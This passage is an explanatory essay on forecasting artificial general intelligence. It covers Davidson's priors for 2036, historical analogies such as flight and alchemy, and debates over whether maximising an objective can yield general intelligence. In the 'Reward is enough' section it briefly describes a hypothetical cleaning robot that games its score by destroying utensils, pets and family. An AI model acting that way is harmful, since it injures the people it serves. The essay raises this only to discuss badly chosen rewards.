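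This also means that a very low estimate today cannot come mainly from the record. For this formula to give Baumann's 1–2% for the ten years after 2018, the first-trial probability must be between about 1/430 and 1/930. A forecaster who chose such a figure in 1956 would have believed that AGI would probably take more than four centuries. Baumann's essay relied on the pace of milestones, but anyone who reaches his estimate from decades of failure alone must start with a prior this low. Davidson similarly finds that, in his framework, the failures up to 2020 tend to keep the chance of AGI by 2036 below 15% but do not justify a figure below about 5%. Anything lower has to come from a prior belief that AGI is very hard, or from evidence that the framework leaves out.

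The choice of start date matters much less when the first-trial probability is low. Under Laplace's rule, nine years of failure leave a 50% chance of success in the next ten, while the 220 years of curve fitting that sceptics count leave 4%. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, those chances are 3.1% and 1.9%. Davidson tried a start date as early as 5000 BC, on the theory that people have always wanted to automate their work. Counting every ancient year in full reduced the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2%. When he weighted each year by how much technology advanced in it, the seven thousand years before 1956 amounted to only 139 trials, and the chance was 3.1%, compared with 4.2% for a start in 1956.

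He also allowed for the possibility that AGI is impossible. A forecaster who gave this a 20% chance in 1956, and otherwise assumed a first-trial probability of 1/300, should have raised it to only 23% by 2020. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, it would have risen to 67%. So the decades of failure should make a forecaster much more confident that AGI is impossible only if they had expected quick success.

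### The estimates for 2036

Counting each year as one trial is crude, because far more work goes into AI in some years than in others. Davidson therefore ran the calculation with two other definitions of a trial. The first is a fixed percentage increase in the total amount of research done so far. He took 4% a year as normal growth for a scientific field, and chose the percentage so that a field growing at that rate would complete one trial a year. AI research was growing at about 11% a year, so it was completing nearly three. The second definition is a fixed percentage increase in the training compute of the largest AI system, which was also growing fast.

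| What counts as a trial | Chance of AGI by 2036: central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 4% | 1.5–9% |
| Growth in research done | 8% | 2–15% |
| Growth in training compute | 15% | 2–22% |
| All combined | 8% | 1–18% |

Faster growth raises the estimates because it packs more trials into the years ahead, but the rise is less than proportional because faster growth also adds failures to the past. The compute estimate is the most speculative of the three. It averages several models, some of which rely on guesses about how much compute AGI needs, based on the workings of the human brain or the whole of animal evolution. The combined figure starts with equal weight on the three definitions and 10% on AGI being impossible, then shifts weight away from the versions that gave AGI the highest probability of arriving by 2020.

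These estimates are from 2021 and deliberately ignore how close AI systems are to AGI. Davidson imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956, hearing only how many researchers and how much compute the field uses each year, and that AGI has not arrived. He asks what that person should believe, without knowing that a machine has beaten the world's best Go players or written a passable essay. Davidson thought this omission made his near-term figures too high, because AI systems in 2021 were plainly well short of AGI. When he ruled out AGI before the end of 2025, his central estimate for 2036 fell from 8% to 4.6%, partly because fewer years remained. If systems have since come close to AGI, the omission makes the figures too low.

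The 8% is best used as a starting point by someone who has not yet looked at the technology. It is uncomfortable for both sides because it is well above the 1–2% that Baumann allowed for a shorter period, but far too low to call AGI by 2036 likely.

### Whether a year of research is a trial

A more basic complaint is that building AGI is nothing like tossing a coin once a year. A reader made it in the comments on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, a 2022 explanation of Davidson's framework. The reader argued that attempts at any particular invention have practically no chance until the necessary knowledge and materials exist, and that success then soon becomes almost inevitable. On this view, there is no "first trial" at AGI, and assigning it a probability is meaningless.

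Another reader offered Thomas Edison's light bulb as a counterexample. Edison tested thousands of materials for the filament, and carbonised cotton would have worked if he had tried it sooner, so each test was something like a lottery ticket. The critic answered that Edison joined late in the bulb's development. Ancient Greek inventors could not have made an electric light bulb in hundreds of years of trying. By the early nineteenth century there were expensive bulbs that soon burned out, and the first patent came about forty years before Edison's work. A constant chance of success per trial might describe his search for a filament, but not the whole history of electric lighting.

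The critic is right about the history, but Davidson had anticipated the problem and tested models in which AGI requires several separate achievements, either in any order or one after another. These models give almost no chance of success in the early years and a higher chance later. He set them to give the same chance of AGI within the first hundred years as the simple model. After about fifty years of research, their yearly chances were within a factor of two of the simple model's, and usually higher. With a starting chance equivalent to 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4.2% if AGI required a single achievement, 5.4% if it required two, and 6.9% if it required a hundred.

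These models give such similar results because they don't include the number of achievements still missing, which could be just one. A sceptic who can name the missing pieces gets a very different answer. Davidson worked through an example in which several independent problems have each resisted 64 years of effort, using Laplace's generous starting point for each. With one problem left, the chance of solving it by 2036 is 20%. With two it is 4%, and with three it is 0.8%, because all of them have to be solved in the same sixteen years.

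That is a much stronger sceptical argument than counting years, but it holds only if the problems are unsolved and independent of each other. If a single advance, such as training larger networks on more data, makes progress on all of them, multiplying the chances of solving each one is a mistake. Whether a single advance can do this depends on how the methods work.

The objection about trials also does not help a sceptic who relies only on the record of failure. If early attempts had no chance because the prerequisites were missing, their failure is no evidence about whether later attempts will succeed. The question is then whether the prerequisites are in place now.

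### Flight, nuclear energy, alchemy and perpetual motion

People have given past failures both too much and too little weight when predicting new technologies. Flight is an example of too much. In October 1903 the American scientist Samuel Langley's piloted aeroplane fell into the Potomac River on launch, and the New York Times suggested that a working flying machine might take between one and ten million years to develop. The Wright brothers flew one that December, although Wilbur had told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for another fifty years.

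Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, said in September 1933 that anyone who expected a source of power from the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Nine years later a reactor was running in Chicago. Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* uses nuclear energy and flight as examples of how quickly a science can move. Physicists had built a bomb by 1945, only 15 years after a time when they did not know of the strong nuclear force. People were on the Moon in 1969, although there had been no sustained powered flight in 1900.

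In other cases, such as alchemy and perpetual motion, a long record of failure correctly predicted more failure. Alchemists tried for many centuries to turn lead into gold by heating, dissolving and mixing, and every attempt failed. Inventors of perpetual-motion machines also failed, and in 1775 the Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would stop examining their proposals.

Someone in 1903 could have told flight apart from perpetual motion without knowing how either would turn out. Birds proved that heavy objects could fly. There had also been partial successes. Langley's unpiloted, steam-driven model had flown more than half a mile in 1896, and by 1902 the Wrights had a glider they could steer. A count of piloted, powered flights would have shown only failure, even though lift, engine power and control were all improving. Perpetual motion had no example in nature and no partial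 successes, since every machine ran down. The Academy had also argued against it from mechanics, on the grounds that a force cannot produce an effect greater than its cause. In the 1840s the law of conservation of energy extended that argument to every kind of machine.

Nuclear energy was harder to predict. The heat from radium had shown that atoms contain a great deal of energy, and in 1932 physicists in Rutherford's own laboratory split lithium atoms with a beam of protons. But very few of the protons hit a nucleus, so the beam used far more energy than it released. Rutherford was right about that method. The reactor used a different one, a chain reaction of neutrons in uranium, and in 1933 nobody knew that uranium could split. Similarly, by 1789 Antoine Lavoisier could list gold and lead among the substances that chemistry was unable to break down, which explained why the alchemists had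 failed. But in 1941 physicists made gold by bombarding mercury with neutrons. In both cases, the failures were good evidence that the methods people had been using wouldn't work, but weak evidence that the goal was impossible.

Birds showed that flight was physically possible, and Davidson points out that human beings do the same for general intelligence. He adds that most experts regard AGI as feasible in principle. Neither is true of the philosopher's stone. A large and growing field is also working on AGI, while hardly anyone now works on alchemy. In his framework, alchemy would therefore get an earlier start date, a higher initial chance of being impossible and very few new trials.

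These signs help to separate the possible from the impossible, but they are much less useful for predicting when something will be achieved. Controlled fusion has a natural example in the Sun, well-understood physics and decades of improving experiments, but there is still no fusion power station. A natural example also doesn't show which method will work. Would-be aviators failed for centuries to fly by copying the flapping wings of birds, and the aeroplane succeeded with fixed wings and a separate propeller. Chemistry eventually explained why alchemy's methods would fail even with better equipment and more money. A sceptic would need a similar explanation to put function maximisation in the same class.

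## The case that maximising an objective cannot yield general intelligence

Several sceptics have tried to explain why maximising an objective function would prevent a machine from becoming generally intelligent, much as chemistry explained why alchemy failed. If one of these explanations is right, the limits of the method explain why decades of research have not produced AGI.

### Fitting functions instead of building models

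A common complaint in the 2010s was that neural networks fit functions but do not build models of the world. Darwiche (2017), in *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?*, illustrates the difference with a balloon that raises a lever as someone blows air into it. An experimenter can measure the air and the lever's height many times and fit a function that predicts one from the other. A model of the mechanism would also predict what happens if someone pinches the balloon, but the function cannot, because the data contain no pinches and nothing in the function represents the balloon.

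Darwiche describes a related argument that the computer scientist Judea Pearl makes in *The Book of Why* (2018). A driver with a map can plan a way around a blocked road, but a driver with only a list of turns is stuck. Nobody could write a list for every combination of open and blocked roads. With 20 roads there are 2²⁰ combinations, more than a million, and with 300 there are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe, so a function of limited size cannot store an answer for each.

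A small experiment shows that a network can fit its training data without learning the rule. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, recalls training simple networks in 1997 to copy a number, so that f(12) = 12. He wrote the numbers in binary and trained the networks only on even ones. They learned to copy those and some even numbers they had not seen, but failed on every odd number, for example giving 14 for 15.

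The last binary digit of an even number is always 0, so the correct last output was always 0 too. The correct rule, "copy the last digit", therefore had exactly the same loss as "always write 0". Because the last input was always 0, gradient descent also never adjusted the weights leading from it.

Marcus, a psychologist, saw the same weakness behind many of the ten limits he listed for deep learning. Networks did well near their training examples and broke down further away. He wanted to keep deep learning but thought that AGI would also require other tools. His examples, and some of Darwiche's, now serve as a test of the argument:

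| Difficulty in 2017–18 | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Learning a word from its definition, such as "schmister" for a sister aged between 10 and 21 | Overcome. GPT-3 used made-up words correctly after one definition in 2020 |
| Common sense, such as whether a polyester shirt would make a salad | Largely overcome. Language models routinely answer such questions |
| A science test for middle-school pupils | Overcome. A program from the Allen Institute for AI scored over 90% on eighth-grade multiple-choice questions in 2019 |
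| Combining familiar words into new commands | Partly overcome. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, who had reported the failure, published a network in 2023 that handled new combinations but not longer sequences |
| Needing huge numbers of examples | Partly overcome. Models pick up new tasks from a few examples, but only after pretraining on trillions of words |
| Images that fool a classifier, such as a 3D-printed turtle it labels a rifle | Not overcome. No complete defence exists |

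The networks behind these successes still learned by maximising an objective. More varied data helped because it penalises shortcuts such as "always write 0", which fails once the training set includes odd numbers. The design of the network also helped. A network that applied one copying rule to every digit would have handled the odd numbers, and Marcus notes that convolution, which reuses the same weights across a picture, lets a network recognise an object wherever it appears.

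Pearl's argument rules out a stored list of answers, but a function can also compute its answers. A short route-finding program takes a map and a set of blocked roads and returns a route for any of the million combinations. Darwiche leaves open whether training will find such a program. He grants that a network might one day learn something as complex as playing Go purely from examples, given enough data, computing power and better techniques. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind came close to this in chess by training a network to copy a strong program's evaluations. The network played fast games at grandmaster level without searching ahead.

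The distinction also has little bearing on function maximisation in general. Darwiche points out that a program can learn the numbers in a model, or even the model's structure, from data. It would normally do this by maximising a score, such as the probability of the data. If he and Pearl are right, the solution could be a different kind of program that engineers still train by maximising a function.

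### Objectives that lead into dead ends

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who study artificial evolution, argue that the objective itself is the problem. A score can reward steps that lead away from the goal, which is known as deception. To demonstrate this in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), they bred small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. In one version, the networks whose robots finished closest to the goal had the most offspring. In the other, called novelty search, the goal played no part in selection, and networks did well if their robots finished far from where other robots had finished, measured as the average distance to the nearest of those points. Each run tested up to 250,000 networks.

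Both methods always solved the easier of two mazes, but selecting for closeness took about 56,000 tests on average and novelty search about 18,000. The harder maze had a dead end near the goal, with a wall in between. Novelty search solved this maze in 39 of 40 runs. Selecting for closeness solved it in 3, no better than choosing parents at random, which solved it in 4.

To get around the wall, a robot first has to move away from the goal, which lowers its score. Robots that drive into the dead end score well, so they have offspring that also drive into it. Novelty search soon stops rewarding robots for reaching the dead end, because many have already been there.

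Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, suggest that searching for a fixed objective may limit what machine learning as a whole can achieve. They expect the problem to get worse as goals become more ambitious, since the early steps towards a distant goal rarely look like progress. For example, on a website where visitors bred pictures by picking the ones they liked, one line of pictures led to a skull, although its ancestors had not looked like skulls. When researchers made the skull the target and let a program evolve pictures towards it for 30,000 generations, the results were poor.

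The maze favours novelty search because it contains few places to go, so a robot that keeps reaching new ones will eventually reach the goal. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall and let robots wander off without limit, novelty search also failed in nearly every run. Novelty search also maximises a score, since it selects the networks rated most novel, though the scoring changes as more robots finish. The experiments are therefore evidence against rewarding closeness to a distant goal, rather than against maximising functions. Pretraining rewards a language model for predicting the next word, not for closeness to general intelligence, and this gives useful feedback from the first step.

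Gradient descent can also reproduce the skull almost perfectly, although evolution towards the same target failed. Lehman, Stanley and two colleagues therefore now object to what training leaves inside the network, rather than to whether it reaches its objective. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), they propose that training towards a specific objective tends to scatter information about one thing across disconnected parts of a network and to tangle together behaviours that should be independent. Changing a single weight could open the skull's mouth in the network that visitors had bred, but tended to distort the whole image in the network that gradient descent had trained to draw the same picture.

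If large models have the same defect, they should be worse at generalising, creating and learning new things than their scores suggest. This is still a hypothesis, and the main demonstration involves small networks that draw pictures. The hypothesis also describes a tendency of current training, which a better method might avoid.

### Fixed data and fixed goals

People keep learning throughout their lives and decide for themselves what to learn. Neural networks are bad at lifelong learning because training on something new can damage what they have already learned. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, considers this a basic limit of current methods.

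A network with only two weights is enough to show the problem. Suppose that it outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has to learn two tasks:

- Task A is to answer 2 when the inputs are 1 and 1. Starting from zero, gradient descent raises both weights equally and settles on w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1.
- Task B is to answer 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Training on this task alone raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1.

The network now outputs 4 on task A, so its squared error on that task has risen from 0 to 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would have solved both tasks, and training on both together would have found them. The network was large enough, but the objective for task B did not include the error on task A.

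A common remedy, replay, is to mix old examples into the new training. Erden regards it as a workaround. A robot in the world might meet millions of different situations, and storing and rehearsing them would take ever more memory and computation. Other remedies require someone to divide experience into distinct tasks. He also rejects in-context learning as a solution, because it leaves the weights unchanged and relies on patterns from pretraining. He thinks it works for language because the internet had already gathered the necessary text, and he doubts that anyone will soon have an equivalent record of physical actions. He argues that even with such a record, a model could not learn what is absent from its data, so it could not extend human knowledge.

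But Erden overstates the damage when he writes that networks "completely obliterate" existing knowledge. Language models can still write fluent English after further training beyond pretraining. New training often harms old skills, but the damage is usually gradual. The choice of objective is also at fault. Adding the loss on old tasks to the loss on the new one gives a function whose minimum preserves both. The difficulty is doing this over a lifetime of experience, and only measurement can show how well current systems do it.

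A forum post, *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence*, makes a different objection, that next-word prediction rewards learning every pattern in the data, useful or not. A model that learns chess by predicting moves from recorded games has to learn the habits of bad players as well as good ones. The records take up several gigabytes, while the rules of thumb in Stockfish, a leading chess program, fit into 3 or 4 megabytes. The post predicts that new models will barely improve at complex games they have never seen, even as their loss keeps falling.

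The imbalance is real, but a model can predict bad players' moves without playing badly. In 2024, Harvard researchers trained a network only on games by players rated 1,000 or below, and it played at about 1,500 when they had it choose its most probable moves. Players make different mistakes, and these partly cancel out. Reinforcement learning can go further because its reward depends on winning or on reaching a correct answer. According to the post, such training comes too late to repair a model's abstractions. A commenter replied that checking a proof is easier than finding one, so a weaker model can help train a stronger one.

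*Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) is about choosing what to learn. In ordinary reinforcement learning, someone gives the agent its reward, whereas people make up their own goals, often for no practical reason, like the man who holds a record for visiting 46,495 pubs. Gershman, a psychologist, also cites an experiment in which an adult asked four- and five-year-olds to fetch a pencil from a wall. Most took one within easy reach, but when the adult suggested making a game of it, they tended to jump for a high one.

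Gershman proposes that an agent should choose goals by their expected prediction error, the value it can achieve minus the value it currently predicts. Suppose it predicts 0.9 for a goal it has mastered and would achieve 0.9. For an impossible goal, it predicts 0 and would achieve 0. For a third goal, it predicts 0.2 but could achieve 0.6. The differences are 0, 0 and 0.4, so it pursues the third. As it learns, its prediction rises towards 0.6, the difference shrinks, and it moves on to another goal.

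This scheme still maximises a function that depends on the agent's own state. Gershman concedes that it can always be rewritten as a single ordinary problem by treating that state as part of the environment. The advantage of separating the choice of goals from their pursuit is practical, since the agent has less to consider once it has fixed a goal. The human ability to invent goals is therefore compatible with the opposite thesis, from David Silver and colleagues, that maximising reward is enough for intelligence. But that ability does suggest that AI systems need a good way of choosing goals, and Gershman says he has not yet turned his proposal into a practical algorithm.

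### A world that keeps changing

Learning from past data works best when the world stays the same. Marcus's example is Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of flu from web searches. It did well at first but then missed the peak of the 2013 outbreak. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue from this weakness that AGI is impossible.

The argument starts from two kinds of error. The empirical risk of a program f is its average loss on the n examples in its data:

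R̂(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ is the loss on one example, xᵢ is the input and yᵢ is the right answer. The true risk is the average loss to expect on all the cases the program might meet:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)]

If a spam filter misjudges 20 of the 1,000 messages in its training set, its empirical risk is 2%. Its true risk is the share of future messages it will misjudge. With enough data, the two are usually close if the old and new messages come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of message stays as common as it was.

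Landgrebe and Smith hold that human life does not meet this condition because it is non-ergodic. In an ergodic process, one long run gives the same average as many separate runs. Someone who rolls a die 6,000 times will average about 3.5, and so will 6,000 people who roll once each. In a non-ergodic process, the two averages can differ.

They use an example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6) ÷ 2 = 1.05, which looks like growth of 5% a round. But a win followed by a loss multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the typical factor per round is the square root of 0.9, or about 0.949, a decline of about 5%.

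Suppose four players each start with $100 and play two rounds, and each gets a different one of the four possible sequences of results. They end up with $225, $90, $90 and $36. Their average is $110.25, but three of the four have lost money. After 100 rounds the expected average is about $13,150, while the typical player has about 52 cents, because a few very lucky players hold nearly all the money.

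Landgrebe and Smith then reason in four steps:

1. Human intelligence and its surroundings are complex, non-ergodic systems.
2. The situations a machine will meet therefore always differ in distribution from its training data.
3. When the distributions differ, a low empirical risk is no guarantee of a low true risk.
4. Nobody can therefore sample human intelligence adequately, and no machine can learn it.

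The third step is correct, but the fourth does not follow from it. Landgrebe and Smith's own gamble is non-ergodic, yet a program that watched a few hundred rounds could learn both factors and their odds. It could then predict that most players will lose, and could even find a way to win, since a player who stakes only a quarter of their wealth each round multiplies it by either 1.125 or 0.9, and typically gains about 0.6% a round. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the gamble is too simple to represent real complex systems, which lack its regularity. But their argument then depends on human life having too little regularity to learn from, which non-ergodicity does not establish.

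The spam filter could lose its guarantee and still perform well. Suppose a tenth of future messages are of a new kind, and the filter still misjudges 2% of the rest. Its overall error rate will be between 1.8% and 11.8%, depending on how many of the new messages it gets right. No theorem guarantees the lower figure or rules it out. The result depends on how much has changed and whether the filter has learned something that still applies. News and slang change all the time, grammar changes slowly, and arithmetic doesn't change.

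Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will not cope with word sequences that are absent from their training data. Taken literally, this is false, because almost any prompt several sentences long is a new sequence, and language models answer many such prompts well. The prediction is more plausible if they mean sequences unlike anything in the training data, but testing it would require a measure of similarity.

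They also say that the human brain responds well to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and that the brain is entirely physical. A changing world therefore does not stop every physical system from being intelligent. They rule out machines on the grounds that nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of what the brain does, and that a full simulation would need the starting state of about 10²⁶ particles. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will simulate a brain particle by particle, but AGI does not have to work the way a brain does to match what people can do.

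Landgrebe and Smith are more convincing when they criticise a popular argument for AGI, which relies on a proof that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. They point out that the proof does not show that training on a finite set of examples will find the right weights.

### A proof that learning from people is intractable

Another argument for impossibility comes from computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A problem is intractable if no method can solve every case in a number of steps below some fixed power of its size, n. When n is 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

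van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, imagine an engineer called Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of how people behave. They make the task as easy as they can. Dr Ingenia has perfect data and may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The program only has to choose a behaviour that a person might show slightly more often than chance:

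Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

Here A(s) is what the program does in situation s, B is the set of possible behaviours and B_s is the set of human-like ones. If 5 of 100 possible behaviours are human-like, random choice succeeds 5% of the time. The program must beat that by a margin ε(n), which may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than the inverse of some power of their size n.

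The proof works by contradiction:

1. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that a puzzle known as Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, on standard assumptions. Someone receives examples of inputs with yes-or-no labels and a promise that either a small program predicts the labels perfectly or no small program does noticeably better than guessing. The puzzle is to decide which is true.
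2. Suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could give it the examples from the puzzle.
3. They could then test the resulting program on fresh examples. If it beat guessing, a perfect program would have to exist, and if repeated attempts failed, there would almost certainly be none.
4. This would solve the puzzle quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So Dr Ingenia has no fast learning method.

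van Rooij and colleagues conclude that a human-like AI is astronomically unlikely within the next few decades. They call existing systems "decoys" and expect rigorous tests to expose huge numbers of errors, however impressive the systems seem.

The second step is flawed. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) points out that the puzzle's examples can come from any distribution that a computer can sample quickly, while Dr Ingenia's examples come from human behaviour. A method could work well on human behaviour and fail on arbitrary puzzles. The theorem therefore shows only that no method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew.

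Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour in the proof with the labels of photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of images. The mathematics is unchanged, so the proof would show that learning to label these photographs is intractable, but networks have been learning to do it since 2012. The proof would even apply to telling bright pictures from dark ones.

Human behaviour has a great deal of structure. Chess moves obey the rules of chess, for instance, and sentences mostly obey a grammar. A learning method whose built-in assumptions suit that structure can succeed where a blind search would fail, as convolution does with photographs. Guerzhoy considers whether someone could repair the proof by finding a part of human behaviour that is as hard to learn as a secret code. People can follow complicated procedures, but they have limited memory and often write down the steps. If those steps appear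 in the data, the learning problem may become easier. Guerzhoy claims only that this proof fails to rule out AGI, not that he has proved AGI is possible.

The theorem also concerns imitation of humans, while most forecasters define AGI by ability. A chess program that beats every human often chooses moves that no human would, so it could do badly on Dr Ingenia's test because it plays too well. Such a program can learn by playing against itself, without examples of human behaviour.

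### "Never" and "not without a new idea"

Only some of these arguments would rule out AGI from every future version of the method, so they have very different consequences for a forecast.

| Argument | Conclusion, if it is sound | What could overcome the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Darwiche, Pearl and Marcus on functions and models | Not without a new idea | Networks that contain causal models or work together with them |
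| Lehman and Stanley on misleading objectives | Not without a new idea | Rewarding novelty, or training that leaves a network better organised |
| Erden on overwriting | Not without a new idea | Learning that lasts and leaves old knowledge intact |
| Gershman on choosing goals | A human ability still needs a practical algorithm | A workable rule by which agents choose goals |
| Landgrebe and Smith on a changing world | Never | Nothing |
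| van Rooij and colleagues on intractability | Never in practice, by learning from human behaviour | Nothing, for that task |

A sound argument for "never" would settle the matter, but both of these arguments have a gap at their most important step, so they should have little effect on a forecast. Someone who would otherwise give AGI a 20% chance within ten years, and who thinks there is a 5% chance that one of the arguments is right, should lower the forecast to 19%.

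The claim that a new idea is necessary could lower the near-term odds much more, because Brooks allows ten to twenty years between an idea and a solid demonstration. But it is hard to tell in advance which gaps need a new idea. Marcus thought common sense required entirely different tools, but language models acquired much of it through a new network design, more data and more computing power.

A new idea might not replace function maximisation. Novelty search and Gershman's proposal change what the program maximises, and the transformer changed the network but kept the same kind of loss.

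## The case that maximising an objective is enough

Some researchers hold that maximising one score is all that intelligence requires. Silver, Singh and two DeepMind colleagues propose in *Reward is enough* (2021) that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". One of those colleagues, Richard Sutton, had argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods and growing computing power account for most of AI's progress.

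The paper's first example is a squirrel whose brain has one job, to minimise hunger. To do it well, the squirrel has to tell good nuts from bad ones, control its paws, plan where to bury the nuts, remember the places, and bluff so that other animals don't steal them. It gets no separate reward for remembering, but remembering helps it find food. A simple reward can require many abilities because the world is complicated. Even a reward of +1 for each round pebble collected might push an agent to learn about tides, persuade people to help, or set up a pebble-collecting company.

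"Reward is enough" uses AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, as its main evidence. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems. AlphaZero received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of the game, yet it became strong in all three areas and discovered new openings. It also learned chess and the Japanese game shogi by the same method.

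Silver and colleagues conjecture from this that a powerful enough reinforcement learner, in a rich enough environment, would develop general intelligence. They offer no guarantee about how much experience it would need, and grant that someone could construct environments in which learning fails. So the thesis bears on whether this route can lead to AGI, but gives very little indication of when it would.

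A rich environment also doesn't always require the abilities on the list. Silver and colleagues describe a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness and therefore has to recognise utensils, follow conversation and encourage children to make less mess. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, answers that it could instead destroy the utensils, the pets and the family. To prevent this, a designer has to add constraints, which brings human intelligence back into the process. Glukhov is right that a program will take a shortcut if the score permits one. But this is mainly a reason to worry about badly chosen scores, because a robot that could remove the owners from a house against their will would still be intelligent.

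### Several goals and one number

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) object that a single number cannot represent every way of balancing several goals. The usual method is to take a weighted sum of the scores for each goal. Suppose a delivery robot has three plans. One scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, another scores 0 and 10, and a balanced plan scores 4 and 4. If speed has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the totals are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two totals is always at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the balanced plan.

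But a single number does not have to be a weighted sum. Multiplying the two scores gives 0, 0 and 16, so the balanced plan wins. Reinforcement learning usually gives rewards step by step, though, and with a product, the reward for each step depends on what happened earlier. If the robot has 2 points for speed and 3 for safety, one more point for speed raises the product from 6 to 9, so the reward should be 3. If it has 2 and 0, the same improvement leaves the product at 0, so the reward should be 0.

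Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, meaning records of everything an agent observes and does, and between gambles over histories. Four conditions from the economic theory of choice come first:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
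- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: its preference between A and B stays the same if both come with an equal chance of some third outcome.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

If all four hold, a utility function u exists that gives each history a number, and the agent prefers whichever option has the higher expected utility. The reward for a new step t after a history h can then be the increase in utility:

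r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, apart from a constant. A reward that depends only on the latest step requires a fifth condition. Roughly, adding the same event to the start of two histories can only multiply the difference between their utilities by a factor that depends on that event alone.

Vamplew and colleagues' better example is an absolute priority, which violates continuity. Suppose an operator thinks no profit can make up for an accident. Let A be profit without an accident, B neither profit nor accident, and C an accident. Any gamble between A and C with even the slightest chance of C is worse than B, while A for certain is better than B, so no such gamble is as good as B. No expected reward can express this goal. But few people have such priorities, since anyone who drives to a shop accepts a tiny risk of death for a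 modest gain. It is hard to see why a machine would need them to be intelligent, though they might make it safer.

Vamplew and colleagues also point out that goals change. If fuel becomes expensive, a self-driving car trained on one fixed mix of speed, comfort, safety and fuel use has to learn again, whereas a car that tracks each of them separately can adjust at once. This is a good engineering argument for separate scores, but developers could instead put the current priorities in the agent's input and reward it for following them, much as they train language models to follow instructions.

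They concede that a single reward is enough for acquiring knowledge, for imitation and for the basic use of language. They also describe natural selection as optimising for one thing, reproductive fitness, although the animals it produced have many competing drives. If that is right, a process that optimises for a single score can produce something with several goals.

### Circularity, and what reward selects from

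Herbert Roitblat, a cognitive scientist, thinks the thesis explains nothing. In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, he argues that Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success by reward, and then present reward as the cause of intelligence. He compares this to explaining wealth by the accumulation of money.

The charge applies to the thesis in its most general form, but not to the prediction that training on one score will produce abilities that nobody scored. That prediction can fail for a particular system. AlphaZero, for example, might have learned sharp tactics and stayed poor at openings. But the prediction is hard to refute in general, because Silver and colleagues do not say how rich an environment or how powerful an agent has to be, so they could blame any failure on too simple an environment or too weak an agent.

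Roitblat's other, more useful objection is that reward selects among behaviours that already occur and cannot create them. A mouse in a cave will not learn to fly and navigate by sonar, however much it would benefit. Roitblat attributes much of AlphaZero's success to the rules, board representation and search method that its designers gave it. DeepMind's later program MuZero matched AlphaZero without using the rules to plan. It learned to predict the consequences of its moves instead, though its designers again supplied the search method.

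In language, useful behaviour to select from is very scarce. With a vocabulary of 40,000 words, there are about 10⁴⁶⁰ possible 100-word answers. An untrained model would almost never produce a correct one, so every attempt would score zero and training would have nothing to reinforce. Pretraining on text solves this by giving the model sensible attempts to start from.

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) analysed this division of labour on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Their training data mixed short solutions with a few long ones that spelled out the reasoning. Next-word prediction alone needed extreme amounts of data or computing to learn the task. Reinforcement learning afterwards enabled the model to generalise, and its answers grew longer.

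A calculation with invented figures shows why this can happen. Suppose a pretrained model works through the bits in 10% of its attempts and always gets those right. In the other 90% it guesses, and is right half the time. Each round of training teaches the model to copy the mix of methods found among its correct attempts. This doubles the ratio of worked attempts to guesses every round, so the share of worked attempts rises from 10% to 18%, 31%, 47% and then 64%. If that share had started at zero, it would have stayed at zero.

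Roitblat is right about reward, but his point does not extend to function maximisation as a whole, because the pretraining that supplied the raw material also maximised a function.

### What evolution shows

Bats, unlike Roitblat's mouse, can fly and use sonar, yet they descend from animals that could do neither. Natural selection produced both bats and the human brain without foresight, by keeping the variants that left more offspring. Chalmers concludes that if a process without foresight could produce human-level intelligence, engineers who can look ahead should be able to as well, and before long. Silver and colleagues see reproductive success as one of many rewards that could have produced such intelligence.

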